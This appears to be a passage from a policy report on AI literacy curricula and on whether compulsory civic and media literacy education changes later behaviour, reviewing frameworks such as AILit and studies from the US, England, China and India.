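Lund and Teel object that such frameworks train careful consumers and leave out power. They draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that systems of knowledge both describe the world and determine what people can say about it and who has the authority to say it. They argue that a language model is such a system because its answers reflect the balance of its training data, in which formal publications and English-language writing outweigh oral traditions and marginal sources. Someone who checks only whether an answer is accurate will miss this imbalance. For example, a chatbot's summary of a housing reform might be accurate and still describe the reform entirely from the landlords' side.

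Their second step draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised a "banking" model of teaching in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. Students taught this way learn to adapt to the world rather than change it. Lund and Teel see the same pattern in AI literacy, where institutions deposit skills so that people can take part in the economy more efficiently. They would add lessons on who owns and funds AI development, how training data limits what a model can represent, and how governments regulate AI or fail to. Pupils would also practise "counter-prompting", which means asking a chatbot for the dominant view on a question, then a dissenting view, then the perspectives missing from its training data.

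Lund and Teel apply the argument to four frameworks: the Labor Department's, UNESCO's, Penn State University's and AILit. In all four they find "no substantive treatment of training data politics, governance participation" or the structural conditions under which AI produces knowledge. They grant that the frameworks differ in ambition. UNESCO describes students as co-creators, Penn State covers equity, labour and democracy, and AILit supposedly treats learners as "ethical stewards".

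That last phrase comes from a World Economic Forum (2025) article inviting comments on the draft framework, not from the draft itself. The article is the only source that Lund and Teel cite for AILit. The framework's own text fits their description less well. Pupils following AILit learn that AI depends on human labour under "unequal global conditions", and that developers may have obtained data unethically or without consent. They also study how institutions use AI to serve particular interests. This is at least some treatment of the politics of training data, although it is brief and a teacher could easily skip it.

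The "Shape AI" domain is the best evidence against Lund and Teel, at least on paper. Its introduction presents AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable", and it aims for pupils to see themselves as responsible creators rather than passive consumers. But the domain teaches pupils to shape AI as designers do. They choose data for a recycling sorter, write evaluation criteria for a music app and improve a tool that predicts which library books will be in demand. These are good exercises, and a person who has seen how much depends on the choice of data may well be less ready to trust a score. Yet most adults will never be able to adjust the systems that affect them. They can influence those systems only as voters, complainants, union members or customers, and AILit has no exercises for these roles. Schools are also likely to teach this domain least, because it builds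 on the other three and, according to the framework, may need extra time and support.

Lund and Teel are right about governance. The OECD and the Commission write in the section on ethics that they want pupils to promote responsible decisions about AI in their communities, but no competence has pupils practise this. The closest is an advanced activity on the environment, in which pupils research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies that would help. The activity could also have included finding out who decides on those policies and how to reach them. Such teaching is feasible, judging by a case study Lund and Teel cite of a curriculum on AI and human rights for middle school pupils.

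### Who writes the lessons, and who pays

Lund and Teel claim that the omission is no accident, because the institutions that produce AI literacy curricula "are typically the same institutions that create AI systems". Their own examples do not support this. A government department, a university, a UN agency and a pair of intergovernmental bodies wrote the four frameworks, and none of them sells AI. If industry influences the curricula, it does so less directly.

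Any industry influence on AILit would come through CodeAI, formerly Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computer science in schools. Its staff managed the project, did research, drafted the text and processed the feedback, while the Commission co-funded the work and contributed expertise. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies have long been major donors to CodeAI. The expert group came mostly from universities, public bodies and non-profits. AILit contains no lessons on particular products, but its introduction relies on Microsoft for its descriptions of generative and predictive AI, and on a survey by Google and the agency Livity for the claim that most European teenagers use AI weekly.

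None of this proves that donors shaped the content. The critical passages about companies' interests were added after the draft, which suggests that donors had no veto. A subtler effect is possible, because an organisation devoted to teaching computer science will tend to see the active citizen as someone who builds things. A civil liberties group given the same commission would probably have included less about building prototypes and more about making complaints.

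The consultation could have corrected for this, but its survey reached few of the people with most at stake in being able to challenge AI. The AILit Framework's *From Draft to Dialogue* reports that more than 1,200 people took part in meetings and over 800 completed the online survey. Teachers made up 41 per cent of survey respondents and designers of learning materials 15 per cent, while young people made up 3 per cent, or about 25 people, and parents 1 per cent.

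AI companies are more directly involved in training American teachers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big national teachers' unions, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft was to give $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, including $2 million in kind, such as technical support and computing resources. Anthropic put in $500,000 for the first year. The academy aimed to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about one in ten of the country's teachers.

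That is about $58 per teacher, enough for a short course but hardly for sustained training. Short courses tend to focus on what teachers can use the next day, and the most readily available tools are the funders' own. The union runs the academy, which gives it some independence that a company's own courses lack. But all three funders sell chatbots and gain when teachers are comfortable with them, whatever the course contains. This kind of funding can tilt a course toward use without censoring anything, if nobody pays for a session on how a school could refuse a product.

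Supporters of industry involvement reply that schools cannot do this alone. The OECD and European Union report that only about a third of teachers in the OECD's 2024 survey used AI, and that most of the rest said they lacked the knowledge or skills. Companies know how their models fail and can explain it. Safe use is also a public good in its own right. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72 per cent of American teenagers had used AI companions, which are chatbots built for personal conversation, and some had confided in them instead of in a person. A lesson that makes a 14-year-old more careful with these chatbots is worth having even if it never leads her to contact a regulator, and it would be perverse to turn it down because Microsoft paid for the teacher's course.

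This reply is convincing for the technical and safety parts of the curriculum but not for the rest, because AI companies have no special expertise in appealing against a benefits decision or questioning a city's purchase of surveillance software. Data protection authorities, ombudsmen, unions and legal advice centres have that expertise. It would make sense for companies to help explain the technology and for others to teach people how to challenge those who use it, with public money for the second part, since no company has a reason to fund it.

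### Whose job is it to prevent harm?

Another objection to literacy policy is that it shifts responsibility from firms to individuals. If a chatbot invents a safe dose of a medicine, its developer can reduce such errors for every user at once, whereas a lesson helps only the people who had it, remember it and apply it each time. When governments respond to such errors with more education, they leave the more efficient remedy unused and imply that people who were misled should have known better. Claude Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025) make a related argument about schools in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*. They contend that enthusiasm for AI literacy, and the plan to test it internationally, draw attention away from old structural problems such as teacher shortages and unequal conditions.

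Parts of AILit do place the burden on the individual. In the activity on browsing history, pupils weigh the money they might save against the risk to their privacy, and discuss the pros and cons of using the tool. The activity does not cover whether the company should be allowed to collect the data. One of the draft's model pupils, 15-year-old Omar, notices targeted advertising and changes his account settings. The activity comparing the responsibilities of individuals and platforms would have raised the objection directly, but it is not in the final version.

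The objection is weaker as an account of what governments are doing. Governments can educate the public and regulate firms at the same time, just as they require drivers to take lessons and cars to pass crash tests. To show that literacy has displaced regulation, critics would need a case in which lawmakers relaxed firms' duties because the public was better taught. The EU's 2026 amendment is not such a case, because it postponed the rules on high-risk systems and also weakened employers' literacy duty.

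The content of the lessons matters more here than their existence. A course that teaches pupils only to protect themselves suggests that protection is their job. One that also covers what developers and public bodies owe them would lead them to expect more of firms. AILit could do this with small additions. For example, the class that redesigns the library's prediction tool could write to the library to ask what data it really uses, and discuss what to do if nobody answers.

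## Has compulsory civic education changed how people later behave?

Lessons about AI are too new for anyone to know how the pupils who take them will behave as adults. The nearest precedent is civic education, which governments have long required schools to teach in the hope of producing active citizens. Researchers have followed some of those pupils into adulthood. Most of this research concerns voting, because surveys and official registers have recorded it in much the same way for decades, whereas nobody keeps comparable records of who complains to an agency or speaks at a public meeting.

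### An old dispute

In the 1960s, American political scientists began to check whether high-school courses on government made any difference. Langton and Jennings (1968), in *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States*, used a national sample of students, some of whom had taken such courses. They asked six factual questions, such as how many years a US senator serves. They also measured students' interest in politics, how often they followed the news and discussed public affairs, and whether they thought people like their parents had any say in government. The courses made little difference, and this did not vary consistently with how students rated their teachers. Black students seemed to gain more than white students, but the detailed analysis of Black students included fewer than 200 people.

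Research on the subject then declined for years, probably because of such results. Niemi and Junn (1998) revived the argument in *Civic Education*, which used a much fuller national test of high-school seniors. They found that students who had taken civics courses knew more about government, even after allowing for differences in home background. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic engagement, went further in *civic ed does work*, writing that he could not imagine anyone still citing the 1968 study as relevant. He pointed to newer evaluations in which government classes, discussions of controversial issues and community service had improved knowledge, skills and behaviour, but conceded that nobody could be sure the knowledge lasted into adulthood.

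The studies in this dispute could not show whether civics lessons change how adults behave. The 1968 study questioned students who were still at school and mostly too young to vote. The newer evaluations often compared students who chose civics courses with students who did not, and those who chose them probably already cared more about politics.

### A test for every graduate

A recent wave of American laws gave researchers a better opportunity to study this question. In 2015 the Joe Foss Institute, a civic education organisation, began lobbying states to make high-school students take the civics test used for citizenship applications. Applicants answer only 10 of its 100 questions, whereas students typically answer all of them, according to Education Week (2023). Lucian Spataro, who once ran the institute, told the paper that the hope was to force schools to make civics a priority, and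 the campaign's slogan was "If it is tested, it is taught". Seventeen states passed laws of this kind within about two years. *The Civics Education Initiative 2015-2017*, from the Education Commission of the States, records that others refused mainly because legislators did not want another high-stakes test and doubted that memorising 100 facts amounted to learning civics.

*The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education* (Jung and Gopalan, 2023) used difference-in-differences to test whether the laws raised turnout. It compared 15 adopting states with 34 others, counting the District of Columbia as a state. The data came from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey that asks people after each election whether they voted. The main sample was 36,627 responses from citizens aged 18 to 22, covering the seven presidential elections from 1996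 to 2020. The laws took effect between 2016 and 2019, so in practice only the 2020 election could show their effect.

Turnout in the adopting states changed by 0.2 percentage points less than in the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. About half of the age group reported voting. The table shows the 0.2-point estimate alongside the main alternatives Jung and Gopalan tried.

| Comparison | Effect on turnout, in percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
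|---|---|---|
| All 15 adopting states against the 34 others | −0.2 | −4.5 to 4.2 |
| Only the 8 states where students must pass the test to graduate | +2.4 | −2.4 to 7.3 |
| Only the 7 states where they need not pass it | −2.3 | −7.1 to 2.5 |
| Leaving out comparison states with high enrolment in advanced history and government courses | +2.6 | −1.9 to 7.1 |
| Leaving out comparison states that already had strong civics requirements | −4.2 | −9.0 to 0.7 |
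| Also subtracting the change among people aged 28 to 32 | +3.6 | −1.1 to 8.3 |

Jung and Gopalan conclude that they can rule out a gain of more than about five points. The main comparison supports this, but three of the others are consistent with a gain of seven or eight. The last row covers people aged 28 to 32, who had left school before any of these laws and so could not have been affected by the test. Their turnout in the seven weaker states still fell by about seven points relative to the comparison states. Most of this gap disappeared when Jung and Gopalan allowed each state its own long-term trend, but it suggests that something besides the test was moving turnout in those states. A real gain of two or three points could therefore have gone undetected. Jung and Gopalan's most alarming figure, a fall of 9.7 points among young Black voters, also needs caution because it comes from one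 of five versions of the model, and the other four estimate an effect close to zero.

Survey respondents also tend to say they voted when they did not. This matters less for a comparison over time, unless the lessons made students more eager to look like good citizens. In that case, the bias would have inflated the laws' estimated effect, which is still near zero.

The study's other weaknesses make a real effect harder to detect. Some of the 18- to 22-year-olds in adopting states had never taken the test. In Arkansas, where the requirement began in the 2018–19 school year, probably only those aged 18 to 20 had. Leaving out people too old to have faced the requirement did not change the result. The election took place during a pandemic, and the study used midterm elections only as an extra check, so a longer-term effect remains possible.

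Enforcement also varied between states. In Arkansas a coordinator at each school uploads students' results to a state system, while in Minnesota schools run the test as they like and report nothing to the state. Jung and Gopalan contacted education departments and found that states did not collect data on how schools administered the test, so a legislature could not have learned from state records whether schools were carrying out its law.

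The states also added very little teaching to go with the test. As far as Jung and Gopalan could tell, none of them adopted a new curriculum. They gave schools a list of the questions and answers to fit into existing lessons, and students could memorise the answers from online flashcards. One question asks which territory the United States bought in 1803, but knowing the answer doesn't help someone find out when voter registration closes. The result is therefore weak evidence about good civics teaching, but much better evidence about what schools do when a state requires an outcome without paying for the teaching.

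### What knowledge does and does not change

Earlier state exams seem to have raised knowledge. *Testing Civics* (Campbell and Niemi, 2016) used national civics tests from 2006 and 2010 and a survey of 18- to 24-year-olds. It found modest evidence that exams teach more when students need them to graduate. There was stronger evidence that requirements most help students who learn least about civics at home, since the gains were largest among Latinos and especially immigrants. These are correlations between state policies and test scores, so some of the difference may come from other features of the states. An earlier paper by Campbell found no significant link between the exams and voting, and Jung and Gopalan reached the same result when they re-examined the exams with a stronger method.

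A randomised trial shows the same gap between knowledge and attitudes. Green and colleagues (2011) assigned some students in 59 schools to an enhanced course on the Bill of Rights, while the rest took their usual civics classes. The students on the enhanced course learned more about civil liberties. But they did not become more supportive of them in any of three later surveys, according to *Civic Knowledge and Cognitive Skills* (2018), a summary by the North American Association for Environmental Education.

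Weinschenk and Dawes (2021), in *Civic Education in High School and Voter Turnout in Adulthood*, followed students for longer. They combined a national study of Americans who were in grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95 with the students' school transcripts, so they did not rely on anyone's memory of lessons. After controlling for family background and cognitive ability, they found that each additional civics or social studies course was associated with a 0.9-point rise in turnout, from about 39.4 to 40.2 per cent for a student taking one course instead of none.

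They then compared siblings, who usually share parents, a neighbourhood and dinner-table conversations about politics. If civics courses cause voting, the sibling who took more should vote more. In about three-quarters of the families, the first two siblings had taken different numbers of courses. None of the courses had a statistically significant effect in this comparison. Weinschenk and Dawes conclude that any real effect is likely to be very small, and note that a postcard campaign can raise turnout by 2 to 8 points at far lower cost.

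The sibling comparison could hardly have detected an effect from hands-on courses with simulations, role play and field trips, because siblings differed in how many of these they had taken in only 3 per cent of families. Before siblings were compared, these courses had shown some of the largest effects, about 3 points per course. By contrast, courses on service learning and civic skills showed no benefit even in the full sample of about 8,500 people. The sibling comparison may also understate the effects of civics courses if a student who takes one persuades a brother or sister to vote.

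Holbein and Hillygus's *Making Young Voters* (2020) offers an explanation for these results. It found that changes in the share of a state's students taking advanced courses in US history or government had no effect on youth turnout. It argues that lack of interest is not the main obstacle. As EdSurge's *Young People Care About Elections* (2020) summarises the argument, young people already want to vote but often do not follow through. The book attributes this to a lack of noncognitive skills, meaning the ability to regulate oneself, persist and work with others. Someone who means to vote still has to register weeks earlier, find the right document and get to the polling station on a working day. Knowing facts such as the number of Supreme Court justices does not help with these tasks.

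### Programmes that raised turnout

Democracy Prep, a network of publicly funded but independently run charter schools, started in Harlem in 2006. Its students visit legislators, testify at public meetings and spend each election day urging passers-by to vote, wearing T-shirts that read "I Can't Vote, but You Can!" In their final year they investigate a social problem, then design and carry out a response. The schools admit applicants by lottery, so Gill and colleagues could compare winners with losers. *A Life Lesson In Civics* (Education Next, 2019) describes the result.

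Their sample was 1,060 applicants to the New York schools. Winning the lottery raised turnout in the 2016 presidential election by 6 points. This is an intent-to-treat effect, and a diluted one, because only 44 per cent of the winners enrolled, while 19 per cent of the losers got in later, for example from waiting lists. The difference is 25 points. If the lottery changed voting only by changing who enrolled, the effect of enrolling is

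6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 percentage points,

which would more than double the students' expected turnout. Gill and colleagues did not take such a large and uncertain number at face value. They combined it with the results of 29 earlier studies of other educational programmes, after halving those results to allow for exaggeration, and arrived at a gain of about 12 points in voting and 16 in registration. Whitesell, Corcoran and colleagues (2020), in *Can Charter Schools Boost Civic Participation*, the version in a political science journal, report the same figures. The 12 depends partly on how much weight one gives to the earlier studies, so the 6-point effect of an offer is the safer number.

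The study cannot show which part of the school produced the gain, since Democracy Prep is demanding in other ways too. Jung and Gopalan cite a lottery study which found that Boston charter schools raised turnout among girls by 6 points, apparently by developing psychosocial skills. Some of Democracy Prep's effect may also come from developing those skills.

Fast Track, a programme for young children that began in 1991, taught no civics. According to the education website Edutopia, it involved about 900 children in 55 schools, and a randomly selected half received home visits, parent training groups, tutoring and friendship groups. In *Childhood Skill Development and Adult Political Participation*, Holbein (2017) matched the children to voter files some twenty years later. He reports in *New research has uncovered a surprising factor that helps people vote*, a summary for the political science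 website Good Authority, that turnout was 11 to 14 points higher among participants. The effect was largest among the poorest. Fast Track had taught participants to manage their emotions and behaviour, and Holbein thinks this helped them act on their intentions years later.

Ordinary schools differ too, though by less. In *High School Effects on Civic Engagement*, Slungaard Mumma (2026) linked nine cohorts of Indiana students to their own and their parents' voting records. Attending a school one standard deviation better at producing voters raised the chance of voting by 2.1 percentage points. Schools that increased voting were not especially good at raising test scores. They tended to have more students with politically active mothers, so classmates may matter more than lessons. She found no sign that civics clubs and similar activities explained the difference, but her data on them were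 crude.

#### Could a law deliver this?

Slungaard Mumma observes that studies of broad civics policies have mostly found no robust effect on voting, while a few studies of specific programmes have. Mandating those programmes would not necessarily reproduce their effects. Families chose Democracy Prep, and its staff joined an organisation whose mission was civic participation. Fast Track needed people to visit children's homes. A law can require a school to take its students to a council meeting, but it cannot make the teacher care whether they speak there, and a reluctant school could comply with a single visit where students only watch.

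The citizenship test spread quickly partly because it required so little. States can set a harder exam, and Craiutu and Ngalande (2024) note in *State Civics Requirements in 2024* that Florida's requires deeper knowledge than the citizenship test. But a harder exam may leave teachers with less time for the activities that might change behaviour.

A programme that is more than a test but less than a whole new school seems able to change behaviour. Slungaard Mumma cites a randomised evaluation by Briole and colleagues (2025) of a civics programme in 200 schools in France, Greece and Spain. Absences and disciplinary incidents fell, marks rose, and pupils reported more diverse friendships. The trial was far larger than anything Democracy Prep could offer, but its outcomes concern life at school rather than political behaviour.

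A legislature could also make voting easier without changing civics lessons. Jung and Gopalan point to studies in which turnout rose when states let teenagers register before they turned 18 or let voters register on election day. Neither policy depends on teaching, and election-day registration also reaches adults who left school long ago.

### England's compulsory subject

England has gone further than the American states. Citizenship has been a compulsory national curriculum subject in its state secondary schools since 2002. Keating and colleagues (2010), reporting the final results of a government-funded study that followed pupils from age 11 to 18, found that those who reported having had a lot of citizenship education were more likely to feel able to influence events and to intend to take part in civic life. The benefit depended on continuing the lessons and was greater where the subject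 had its own weekly slot. *Does Citizenship Education Work?* (Whiteley, 2014) studied the first young people to have the subject throughout secondary school and found gains in political knowledge, participation and the sense of being able to have an effect.

These are the most encouraging results for any compulsory course, but also among the hardest to trust. Citizenship became compulsory across England at once, which left no similar group of English pupils without it. The researchers had to compare pupils who got more of it with pupils who got less. A 15-year-old who already follows politics is more likely to notice and remember citizenship lessons, and so to report having had many. Controlling for earlier attitudes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and pupils who intend to vote at 18 may not do so. American courses also looked effective until researchers compared siblings, and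 nobody has checked the English findings as strictly. Still, the advantage of a regular timetable slot is consistent with American evidence that a test without lessons achieves little. Beijing's minimum of eight class hours of AI a year is much less than England's stronger schools gave to citizenship.

### China's new textbooks

A national curriculum in China changed what students thought. Between 2004 and 2010, the country introduced new upper secondary textbooks province by province. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) used government documents to identify the attitudes officials wanted the books to encourage. They then surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, comparing those who started upper secondary school just before the books reached their province with those who started just after. Because provinces introduced the books at different times, they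 could use a difference-in-differences comparison.

As officials had intended, students who had used the new books viewed China's government more favourably, were more likely to see its political system as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The sample came from one elite university. Some students may have given the answers that seemed safest, but both groups had the same reason to do so.

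The Chinese and American results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Voting takes more effort than agreeing with a textbook, and Cantoni and colleagues also found attitudes easier to shift than behaviour. The Chinese students also used these textbooks for years, whereas the American students spent an hour on a quiz.

A state that can shift its students' attitudes towards its own institutions can presumably also shift their attitudes towards its AI systems. A government that scores benefit claims by software and also writes the lessons on AI has a reason to present the software as dependable. It could do this without lying, by spending most of the lessons on medical scans and weather forecasts and leaving out fraud scores. No study has shown an AI curriculum having this effect, but the possibility means that a rise in public trust after a mandate would be a poor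 measure of its success. A better measure is whether pupils trust reliable systems more and unreliable ones less.

### From voting to challenging a decision

A standard model in political science helps to show how far findings about voting apply to AI. In Slungaard Mumma's version, whether a person votes depends on

R = pB − C + D.

R is the net reward from voting, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, and p is the person's sense of how much their vote will matter. C is the time and trouble of voting, and D is the satisfaction of having done one's duty. In a national election p is tiny, so C and D usually decide whether someone votes. Civics courses are meant to increase D and, ideally, reduce C, but the evidence suggests they do not change either very much.

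Knowledge can change p in an appeal against an AI-assisted decision in a way that it cannot in an election. Suppose that Maria's housing support is worth €4,000 and that she thinks an appeal has one chance in ten, so pB is €400. If the appeal would cost her €500 in lost wages and trouble, she does not make it. Now suppose that a course has taught her to ask which figures the office used and to compare them with her payslips. She finds that the earnings are wrong and judges her chance to be one in two. That raises pB to €2,000, so the appeal is worth making. This is a reason to expect more from AI literacy than from civics, but the gain depends on the office's conduct. If it rejects nearly every appeal regardless of the evidence, p stays near zero however well the claimant has been taught.

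Voting is also easier than contesting a score, which makes the comparison less hopeful. Everybody knows when an election is taking place, parties send reminders, and officials must count each valid ballot. Maria gets no reminder that a score exists, and nobody campaigns for her to contest it. If months of civics teaching can barely raise turnout even with these advantages, a few hours on how AI works will probably not lead many people to make complaints. Jung and Gopalan suggest that knowing the mechanics of voting does more to make voting easier than knowing general facts about politics. The equivalent for AI is practice in requesting an explanation and writing an objection, which current curricula hardly include.

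An average effect on turnout may still understate what a small gain could do for scrutiny, because a single complaint can expose a fault that affects thousands of people who never complain, whereas an extra vote counts only once. If a system wrongly refuses 10,000 claimants and AI lessons lead an extra 2 per cent of them to appeal, the result is 200 appeals about the same kind of error. An effect of that size would have been too small to detect in Jung and Gopalan's data. Whether the appeals exposed the fault would depend on somebody reading them together.

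## Has media literacy teaching made people harder to mislead?

Media literacy teaching resembles AI literacy more closely than civics does, because it trains people to judge whether to believe a convincing claim. Researchers have also tested it in far more randomised trials than civics lessons. Most of the better trials measure discernment, which is how much more accurate a person rates true claims than false ones. A pupil who gives true headlines an average accuracy rating of 3.2 out of 4 and false ones 2.0 has a discernment of 1.2. The gap matters because a lesson that persuaded everyone to reject every headline would reduce belief in false ones without improving anyone's judgement.

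### Tips and single lessons

In April 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines, at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, showed the ten American tips to a random part of a nationally representative US sample. Among those offered the tips, 24 per cent rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. Belief in false headlines fell by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and belief in mainstream ones by about 0.05, so discernment, the gap between the two, rose by about 0.15 points. Guess and colleagues describe this as a 26.5 per cent improvement, which sounds large because the gap was only about half a point to begin with.

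About three weeks later, roughly two-thirds of the gain had disappeared. The researchers also had records of the websites some respondents visited, and the tips had no measurable effect on visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites.

The tips were less effective in India. A highly educated online sample improved by 17.5 per cent, but the gain had disappeared by the second survey. Only 28 per cent of this sample correctly answered questions about the tips' content, compared with 66 per cent of the Americans. The tips had no detectable effect in a mostly rural area of northern India, where interviewers presented them face to face.

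Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a longer lesson on 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 general election. Interviewers spent up to an hour in each person's home. They showed people how to trace a photograph to its source with a reverse image search and how to use a fact-checking website, then explained why four political stories were false. A control group heard about plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, those who had taken the lesson were on average no better than the control group at identifying false stories.

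Supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, became worse at identifying false stories that favoured it. In an earlier version of the paper (Badrinathan 2020), BJP supporters who had the lesson identified 0.135 fewer out of six such stories than BJP supporters who had not, while other people identified 0.277 more. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. The effects are small, and campaign workers were knocking on the same doors that month, which may have made people more partisan than usual. There was also little room for improvement, since people in the study correctly classified about ten of the twelve false stories. Still, the result is a warning for AI lessons, because someone who supports the government may be reluctant to apply what she has learned to the government's own software.

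### Six hours in Bihar

Badrinathan later returned to Bihar with three colleagues to test a much more intensive programme. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 583 villages with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18. The researchers randomly assigned whole villages, so that classmates would mostly receive the same lessons. Pupils in half of the villages took four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The other pupils took four classes in conversational English, so that both groups had similar work and contact with classmates and only the subject differed.

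The first class explained what misinformation is and what harm it does. The second covered bias in the media and in pupils' own thinking. In the third, pupils learned how to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to share it. In the last, they practised responding to a relative who repeats a false claim at dinner, with one pupil playing the parent and another the child. All the examples were about health. The state's rural development agency, Jeevika, offered the course as an official government programme with a certificate, and its local staff reminded families about upcoming classes.

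A few weeks after the last class, pupils rated eight health statements, half of them true. Six had not come up in class, so pupils could not rely on memory alone. Pupils in the villages that had the misinformation classes were 0.32 SD better at telling true statements from false ones. This intent-to-treat effect includes pupils who missed classes. The average pupil attended three of the four, and 53 per cent attended all of them. The pupils also became better at judging sources and less inclined to share false claims or to rely on alternative medicine for serious illness, each by 0.21 SD.

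About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils and found that those who had taken it were still 0.26 SD better at telling true health claims from false ones. A general election had been held since, so they also asked about political stories that had spread during the campaign. The course had avoided politics because a government agency was running it, yet pupils who had taken it were 0.31 SD better at judging these stories. Their parents, who had taken no classes, were 0.27 SD better at judging health claims. The homework and printed summaries that pupils took home may explain this.

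Skill in one subject therefore carried over to another. This is relevant to the complaint that AI curricula leave out credit scores and benefits decisions, because a pupil who learns to question a music recommendation may also be able to question a fraud score. But the Bihar pupils were only asked to judge a different kind of public claim, not to act on their judgement.

The trial also tested whether the course changed what pupils did, and found no significant overall effect. Pupils could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help local government dispel rumours in a crisis. Most pupils in both groups gave the most public-spirited answers available, which left little room for improvement, and volunteering in a survey is easier than doing the work. The null result is therefore only weak evidence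 that the course cannot change behaviour, but there is no evidence that it can.

Amar and colleagues stress that boys who took the course became more willing to act, whereas girls did not. The difference was clear for attitudes, such as willingness to correct a friend. It was not statistically significant for the lottery and the ambassador role (p = 0.15), so it deserves less weight there. Girls learned as much as boys, but Amar and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a girl in rural Bihar faces worse consequences for contradicting people in public. As Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, improving skills is one thing and "changing the space people have to act on them is another". Maria, the claimant whose housing support depends on a wrong score, is in a similar position if she can see the error but has no one to take it to.

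### Volunteers and conscripts

Enrolment in the Bihar course was voluntary, although the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University, describing the approach as "almost forcing media literacy on students". Jeevika's staff visited eligible homes and asked whether the child would like to take part in a government education programme. The researchers drew lots only after they had a list of 20 to 25 interested households in each village. The classes took place after school in community libraries.

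Pupils in both groups had volunteered, so volunteering does not bias the comparison, but it does limit how far the result applies to a mandate. Compulsory lessons also reach pupils who would never have signed up, and nobody knows whether they would gain as much. Encouragingly, the effects varied little with income, caste, religion or party, but none of these measures a pupil's interest in the lessons.

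The teachers were exceptional as well. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. The researchers avoided the state's own schoolteachers, who were overburdened and often absent. Yet their lowest cost estimate, less than $1 per pupil, is for lessons given by those same schoolteachers. The cost was $4.84 per pupil with specially hired teachers and all start-up costs included. A government comparing the two figures could easily choose the cheaper version and wrongly expect it to produce the same results.

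Making the lessons compulsory might also help. Pupils would not have to give up paid work or family duties to attend an extra class, and if everyone in a school took the lessons, that could change what pupils expect of one another. But compulsion does not guarantee attendance. In a 2022 survey, only half of the children enrolled in Bihar's public schools were present on the day surveyors came. Badrinathan's next study, in Brazilian public schools, will compare two ways of teaching media literacy and should come closer to the conditions of a mandate.

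### Ordinary teachers in a required course

A smaller American study already comes fairly close to testing a mandate. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes lessons taught in an urban school district where every high-school student had to take a government course. The researchers trained some of the district's teachers, who fitted six one-hour lessons into the course over three months. Their students improved significantly more at judging online sources than students in matched classes that followed the usual course. The researchers matched the classes rather than assigning them at random, so some of the difference may come from the teachers who took part. But the students had not chosen the lessons, and ordinary district teachers taught them, as would happen under a mandate.

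The lessons taught lateral reading, a habit that the researchers had observed in professional fact-checkers. Lateral readers leave an unfamiliar website almost at once and open new tabs to find out what others say about it. Most students instead study the site itself for clues such as its design or web address. In a sample lesson that Wineburg and colleagues published, the teacher first judges a malaria charity by its website, which looks amateurish, asks for money and has an address ending in .com. Students then search for the charity elsewhere and find that it is highly regarded. They repeat the exercise with a post by a doctor who has hundreds of thousands of followers, and find that US regulators have warned him about illegal claims for his products.

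Six teachers prepared for a pilot of these lessons with a one-day workshop and two online meetings. Their 441 students did better on the test afterwards, though the pilot had no control group. The researchers' main conclusion was that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and they rewrote the course to spend more time on lateral reading. *Lateral reading* (2021) describes an attempt to teach the same strategies in an online college course that students took in their own time, which would be even cheaper.

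| Study | Teaching | Who delivered it | Effect on judging claims or sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, US | Ten written tips | Nobody | Discernment up 26.5 per cent; about a third of the gain left after three weeks |
| Guess and colleagues, rural India | Six tips | Interviewers | None detected |
| Badrinathan | One visit of up to an hour | Interviewers | None on average; worse for ruling-party supporters on stories favouring their party |
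| Amar and colleagues | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks | Specially hired teachers | Discernment up 0.32 SD; 0.26 SD after four months |
| Wineburg and colleagues | Six one-hour lessons over three months | The schools' own teachers, after training | Better than matched classes |

The studies suggest that the amount of teaching matters, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. Adults in Bihar had one hour during an election, while teenagers there had six hours on health. In the teenagers' trial, pupils needed at least two classes to show any effect, and three for most outcomes. Amar and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased because keener pupils came to more classes. They did not assign the number of classes at random, so the minimum useful amount is unknown.

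Pooled results are similar. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, found that programmes with several sessions worked better than single sessions. The average effect was 0.76 SD for discernment and 0.27 SD for reducing belief in false claims. The reported effect on sharing misinformation was larger, at 1.04 SD, which is odd if people share less because they believe less.

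These averages probably overstate the effect of the teaching. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments and found that 81 per cent measured the outcome immediately after the teaching, when a lesson is freshest. Only 28 per cent had registered their plans in advance, which guards against reporting only the favourable results. For a school programme, the Bihar figure of about 0.3 SD is a safer guide than 0.76.

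Droog and colleagues also show that studies rarely measure anything beyond test performance. In their comparisons, 40 results showed people getting better at recognising misinformation and 11 showed no effect. For attitudes to the subject of the misinformation, such as vaccination, four results were positive and nine showed no effect. Only one result concerned behaviour, and there the teaching had not changed which video people chose to watch next.

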